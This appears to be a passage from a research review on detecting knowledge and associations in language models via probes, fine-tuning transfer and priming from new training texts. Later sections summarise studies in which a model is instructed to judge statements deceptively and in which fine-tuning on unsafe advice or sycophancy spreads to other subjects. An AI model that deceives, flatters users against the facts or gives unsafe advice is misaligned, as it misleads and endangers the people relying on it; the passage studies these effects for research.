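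It isn't clear how widely the 40% gap applies. The researchers chose four relations whose answers are hard to guess and, unlike most word associations, either right or wrong. They also used only one wording per question, although their definition of knowledge covers every paraphrase. Another wording might have raised the output scores. All three models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning caused the gap.

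They also did not test models above 9 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in its benchmark but often fail to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial share of the facts they had failed to recall, so a researcher may not always need hidden states to find them.

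### Internal associations and behaviour

Researchers can also use probes to look for stereotypes in models that refuse to discuss them. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models which of two words was more positive. They trained probes on harmless pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", and applied them to pairs such as "Italy" and "Ethiopia". Mistral-7B declined to compare countries, but the probes rated the European country as more positive than the African one in 66% of pairs. The probes couldn't have learned this from their labels, because none of the training pairs contained countries.

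However, the probes may have measured something other than positivity. For example, if the positive training words were also more common, the probes could have favoured countries that appear more often in text. The significance test also treated the pairs as independent, although each country appeared in many of them. And because Mistral declined to answer, there were no answers to compare with the probes' results.

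*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured gender in the hidden states of four models. It averaged the hidden states of nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", over thousands of sentences and found the direction along which the words in each pair differed most. It then measured how far 470 first names lay towards the female end of this direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that used only this position guessed a name's usual gender with 75% accuracy, matching a classifier that used the whole hidden state. With a random direction, accuracy was 47%.

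To measure behaviour, An and colleagues had the models predict people's occupations from short biographies. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, which took more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama correctly identified dietitians more often when they had feminine names (a correlation of 0.68 with the name's femininity) and pastors more often when they had masculine names (−0.55). Because only the names changed, they must have caused these differences.

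For each occupation, they also calculated an "internal coefficient", the correlation between a name's position on the gender direction and the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, the coefficient's rank correlation with the bias in the models' guesses was 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But it missed biased behaviour for nurses and journalists, and it sometimes gave false positives, such as for physicians and accountants. It is therefore a rough guide to the overall pattern but can be wrong about a particular occupation.

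Even these correlations probably overstate how well hidden states alone predict behaviour. The internal coefficient includes the probability that the model gives the occupation, so it partly measures output. An and colleagues changed the names rather than the gender information in the hidden states. Names also differ in frequency and ethnic associations, either of which could have influenced the guesses.

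### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but the model's later layers may not use it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The probe may also be reading a property that usually occurs with the intended one, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), cited in *Before the Choice* (2026), found that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

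A hidden state can contain both the correct answer and the wrong answer the model is about to give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one trained to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. Both worked, but they often predicted different options. The probe for the model's choice was more accurate, often above 90%.

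To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to judge factual statements deceptively. They started with an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each hidden state into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

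They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

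Some of this difference was to be expected, because they had chosen the shared features partly for their effect on the output. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. So the features that only the probe ranked high had some influence on the answers, though less than the shared ones.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how strong an association is either. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes of a speech model identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. This difference doesn't show that the speaker's identity shapes the hidden states more than the sounds do. Likewise, if a probe detects one word association more reliably than another, the first isn't necessarily stronger.

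How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Information that is present but unused still counts as evidence that the model has learned to connect violins with rosin, provided that the controls show the probe did not create the link. But a probe isn't enough to show whether the model will mention rosin or act on a stereotype.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, even though probes could read little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but replacing the states had no effect. A failed probe for "violin" and "rosin" is thus only weak evidence that the model has no link between them. The researcher may have chosen the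 wrong layer, or the model may encode the link in a form that a linear probe can't read.

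## Evidence from further training

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use. Fine-tuning tests whether the model can use that information when it learns something new. The researcher trains the model on one item, then checks whether its answers change for another item that was not in the training examples. If they do, the model may have linked the two items before fine-tuning.

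If a researcher teaches a model that the violin's emblem in a certain novel is a crab, and the model then answers that the cello's emblem is also a crab, it may be grouping the two instruments together, or "crab" may be the only emblem it has learned. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can teach it that the violin and viola have the crab while the trumpet and trombone have the zebra, then ask about the cello and tuba, whose emblems it wasn't taught. A model that always answers "crab" would get only the cello right.

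Because the animals are random and the cello is held out, a model that reliably gets such questions right must be using information about the instruments that it learned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning linked crabs to string instruments but provided no information about cellos. If the researcher had instead assigned each instrument its own random animal, the model could have done no better than chance on the cello.

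### Paris, Munich and the crab

Mehri and Schütze ran this kind of test on 70 relations, including the one between places and continents, with "crab" standing for Europe. They trained each model on the animals for some places, such as Paris, presenting each fact 80 times across four wordings. They then used a fifth wording to ask about a place they had held back, such as Munich. Every model gave the right animal for all the places it had trained on, so a wrong answer for Munich doesn't mean the training was too short.

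They compared three measures for each relation:

- Generalisation is how often the fine-tuned model ranks the right animal first for held-out places.
- Recall is how often the original model ranks the right continent first after a prompt such as "Paris is located in".
- Linear readability, which they call "Pre-linearity", is how well a linear probe can predict the continent from the original model's hidden state for "Paris". They subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

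All three measures give each continent equal weight, however many places it has. A model that always answered "crab" would therefore score no better than chance.

Recall is a zero-shot score because it ranks candidates by their probability after a template. The study therefore compares how well a zero-shot score and a probe predict what a model can learn next. It covered eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, some base models and some with further training. The table gives the range of correlations with generalisation across these models.

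| Predictor of generalisation | Correlation across relations |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large body of pretraining text. Controlling for them means removing the part of each measure that they predict and correlating what remains.

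Linear readability was the better predictor in every model. Recall still added some predictive value, but after controlling for readability, its rank correlation was clearly different from zero in only eight of the eleven models. The figures in the table also imply that recall and linear readability correlated at only about 0.55 in a typical model. A zero-shot score and a probe can therefore give rather different estimates of how well a model has learned a relation.

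The choice of animals made little difference. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.92 or 0.93 in each of three runs with newly drawn labels. It stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts. Further training also seems to matter little, since the correlation was 0.87 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 for the version trained further.

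Some of the high correlation is expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model do similar tasks. Both learn a grouping from labelled examples and apply it to new subjects. Calling the groups "crab" and "zebra" instead of "Europe" and "Asia" makes no difference to a probe. A relation whose groups are easy to separate should therefore score high on both measures, whereas recall involves no training. The result is still informative, because the probe uses only the original model, and fine-tuning could have used information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

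The fine-tuned models' mistakes provide a more detailed test. If a model assigns the zebra to Munich, and the zebra stands for Asia, the researchers can check whether the probe or the original model also ranked Asia highly for Munich. In 21.5% of 37,571 mistakes, the wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its mistakes. For the original model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. The mistakes therefore matched the probe's predictions more often than they matched the zero-shot answers, but neither matched most of them.

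### Recalled facts that don't support new learning

Mehri and Schütze call a fact "active" if the model can build on it in this way, and "inert" if the model can recall it but can't build on it in the task at hand. A model might correctly place Munich in Europe and still fail to give it the crab. Recall and generalisation can therefore disagree in either direction:

| | The model generalises | The model doesn't generalise |
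|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the relation | Both methods find it | Only the zero-shot score finds it |
| The model doesn't recall the relation | Only fine-tuning finds it | Neither method finds it |

A failed fine-tuning test is weak evidence that an association is absent, because the test misses inert facts, which the model can state when asked. Each model also went through every training fact 80 times, which could have encouraged it to memorise the places one by one instead of using what they had in common. Shorter or gentler training might make some inert facts active.

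A relation that the model doesn't recall but can generalise would be a missed association. Mehri and Schütze use recall as a control and don't single out such relations, but their correlations allow a rough estimate of how often recall and generalisation differ. If the two followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of the relations with below-average recall, or about 9 of 35, would have above-average generalisation. The zero-shot score wouldn't necessarily have missed these 9, because below-average recall can still be far better than chance.

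The relations with awkward answers would be a sensible place to look. In one, the model has to complete "By number of inhabitants, Kiruna falls in the" with "lowest population (150 to 39,653)". A model might have learned that Kiruna is a small town without favouring "lowest" over "lower" in this unusual sentence. Fine-tuning avoids that problem because the model only has to assign Kiruna the same animal as other small towns.

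To confirm a missed association, a researcher would need to find recall close to chance with several templates and generalisation clearly above chance. Mehri and Schütze used one recall template per relation, so low recall could just mean that the template was poor. They measured recall on the training subjects but generalisation on the held-out ones, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The test also needs enough held-out subjects. With five possible answers and only five held-out subjects, the minimum the study allows, a model that guessed would get at least three right about 6% of the time, so about four of 70 such relations would pass by luck.

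### When fine-tuning and a probe follow different properties

Even when the model generalises, the training examples may not show which property it used. Suppose all the places labelled with the crab are European and cool, and all the places labelled with the zebra are Asian and hot. The labels fit continent and climate equally well. Testing the model on Sapporo would separate the two explanations, because Sapporo is Asian but cool. If the model gives it the crab, it has followed climate. Munich would get the crab under either explanation, because it is both European and cool.

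For a simple probe, we can work out which property will win. Let $a$ be the average difference between the hidden states of European and Asian places, and $b$ the average difference between those of cool and hot places. If the two effects simply add up, the two training groups differ by $a + b$, and a basic probe scores new places along that direction. Relative to the midpoint between the groups, Sapporo's average position is $(b - a)/2$, so its score is

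$$\frac{(b - a) \cdot (a + b)}{2} = \frac{\lVert b \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2}{2}$$

A positive score means "crab". The probe therefore follows climate if climate changes the hidden states more than continent does, and continent otherwise.

A fine-tuned model doesn't always classify texts by the same property as a probe trained on the model's hidden states, averaged over the whole text. Informal experiments with Qwen3-1.7B trained both kinds of classifier on texts that differed in two properties at once, such as Spanish computer code and English prose. The fine-tuned model then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. Across 37 properties, the rankings by strength under fine-tuning and under the probe had a correlation of only 0.63. Some properties that affect only a few tokens, such as a planted word, influenced the fine-tuned model much more than their effect on the average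 hidden state would suggest.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the probe reads the hidden states. The size of a property's effect at the last token, where the model is about to answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the property's strength in fine-tuning. The instructions also mattered, since naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probe that averaged over the text. A weak result from one method can therefore mean that another property had a stronger influence on the result, even though the model has learned the property the researcher was looking for.

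### How one new text spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a word more likely in contexts the model had not previously linked it to. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts that used a word in an unexpected way. For example, a model trained on a text with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion also became more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this "priming", after the psychological effect in which one experience influences a person's response to a later, related one.

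They used 1,320 texts, with 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from true statements to fantastical stories and randomly ordered words. For each text, the researchers started again from the original model and inserted the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. They then measured how much the keyword's probability had changed after a set of test prompts on the same theme, such as colours:

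$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{mean}_{t} \left[ \frac{P_{\text{after}}(v \mid t)}{P_{\text{before}}(v \mid t)} \right]$$

Here $v$ is the keyword and $t$ is a test prompt. A score of 1 means no change on average, and a score of 100 means the keyword became 100 times as likely on average. Because the score averages ratios, one prompt with a very low starting probability can account for most of it.

Sun and colleagues then tested eight measures that could be taken before training to see which best predicted this score. The best was the probability that the original model gave the keyword at its position in the training text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 usually spread to the test prompts, while those with a higher probability spread very little. The pattern appeared in versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and with both instruction tuning and further pretraining.

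### Why the pattern isn't just arithmetic

A ratio tends to be large when its denominator is small, so one might suspect that low starting probabilities produce high scores automatically. That does happen with the study's other score, which measures how well the model has learned the text itself:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(v \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(v \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the part of the training text before the keyword. If training raises the keyword's probability to nearly 1, a keyword that started at 0.00001 gets a score of about 100,000, while one that started at 0.1 gets about 10. The researchers use the score's denominator as their predictor, so the score and the predictor are bound to be related.

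The priming score has a different denominator, the keyword's starting probability after the test prompts. All 110 texts for "vermilion" use the same test prompts and original model, so they share this denominator. In an invented example, "vermilion" starts with a probability of 0.00002 after "The color of sand is". If one text raises it to 0.01 and another to 0.00004, the ratios are 500 and 2. Because the denominator is the same, the difference comes entirely from training.

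This reasoning holds only when comparing results for the same keyword. "Vermilion" is a rarer word than "purple", so it may start with a lower probability both in the training texts and after the test prompts. Mixing the two words in one comparison could therefore produce some of the pattern from this difference alone. Sun and colleagues also plotted each keyword separately, and the relationship still appeared.

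Texts with improbable keywords tend to be stranger in other ways too, so a shared baseline doesn't prove that a low keyword probability causes the spread. To test for causation, Sun and colleagues took the four texts with the most priming for each keyword and had another model rewrite them to make the keyword less surprising. One text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The new version first called the banana "a bright red-orange color" and then gave the more precise word "vermilion".

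The rewriting reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of this reduction might have occurred anyway, since the researchers had picked the texts with the highest scores. But ordinary rewriting and adding the text's logical consequences both reduced priming less, so the way the new versions led up to the keyword probably mattered. The total spread may have fallen less than the score did. The score counts only "vermilion", but the rewritten text also taught the model to link bananas with "red-orange", so some of the spread may have moved to that word.

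Sun and colleagues say they don't know how a low probability leads to more spread. The model may have to change more to learn a surprising word, and this larger change may also affect other prompts. In PaLM 2, the rise in the keyword's probability in its own text during the first few training steps did correlate with the rise after the test prompts, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

### What the 0.001 threshold means

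The threshold of 0.001 predicts how far a newly trained word will spread, but it doesn't mark the probability at which an association begins. As a test for associations, it would miss links with rare words and accept words that are common after any similar prompt, as fixed cutoffs usually do. Sun and colleagues didn't check it against independent evidence of associations.

Using the threshold in this way would also misinterpret the spread. The keywords that spread most were those to which the original model gave the lowest probability in their texts. If a researcher trained a model on a text about rosin and then found "rosin" more likely after "violin", the increase might reflect an earlier link or priming. The researcher would need to check whether the probability of "rosin" had risen as much after "trumpet" or "drum". Priming was much weaker after prompts on a different theme, so control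 prompts about countries or jobs could fail to detect it.

A little training is enough to cause this problem. The relationship between keyword probability and priming was already present after a model had trained on a text three times, 20 training steps apart. It was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead. A few examples in a prompt may therefore be a safer way to draw out an association than further training, although they can also influence the answer.

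Mehri and Schütze's test is better protected against priming because the model learns all the animals and has to match each one to the right places. If training made "crab" more likely after every place name, the model would get European places right and all the others wrong.

The amount of spread also depends on how the researcher applies the training. Sun and colleagues undid only the largest 8% of the changes to a model's parameters. The model still knew the new text, but the priming score fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Two researchers could therefore teach a model the same text equally well and find very different amounts of spread.

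### How a trained trait spreads

Further training can spread a behavior as well as a word. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on examples of unsafe advice about one subject, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. In one case, the training examples were about medicine and the test questions were about do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Another language model judged the answers.

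The best-known measurements in this kind of study are percentages, but the relationship between two percentages is usually curved near 0% and 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore converted each one to a position on a normal distribution, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

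Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait on the subject used in training, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share on another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts these shares, and $\beta$ is the slope of the line. For medicine and DIY, the line explained 97% of the variation across models and training settings. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced unsafe DIY advice mainly when it also reduced unsafe medical advice.

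Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line could predict a new model's behaviour by fitting it to four models and applying it to the fifth. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always predicting the fifth model's average. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below zero, so the prediction can fail badly for a particular model and subject.

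A researcher can find the line's slope in advance from other models. But to predict how much unsafe DIY advice a new model will give, the researcher still has to train it and measure how often it shows the trait on the training subject. By contrast, researchers measured linear readability and keyword probability before any fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that shifts in a model's hidden states towards a trait can predict changes in its behaviour.

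The spread from medicine to DIY may mean that the model already linked unsafe advice in the two areas, or the examples may simply teach it to give bad advice on any subject. The DIY questions are held out, as Munich was, and the similar slopes in different models suggest that something they had in common before the fine-tuning affects the result. But "unsafe" already has a meaning, unlike the random animal labels, so the results don't rule out the second explanation.

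The choice of layers to train also changes the amount of spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers, the slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of DIY questions, and further training raises the medical figure to 84%, the DIY figure would rise to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37. Both cases use the same original model and training examples, so the amount of spread can't directly measure a link that the model had before training. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost fully to the new subjects.

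The absolute percentages also depend on how the answers are judged. GPT-4o labelled 25.4% of the same 547,156 answers unsafe under the main judge's standard for unsafe advice, but only 4.3% under a stricter set of instructions from earlier research. The slopes for fully trained models were similar under all the judging methods, at about 0.56 to 0.70, so the relationship between subjects is more reliable than any single rate.
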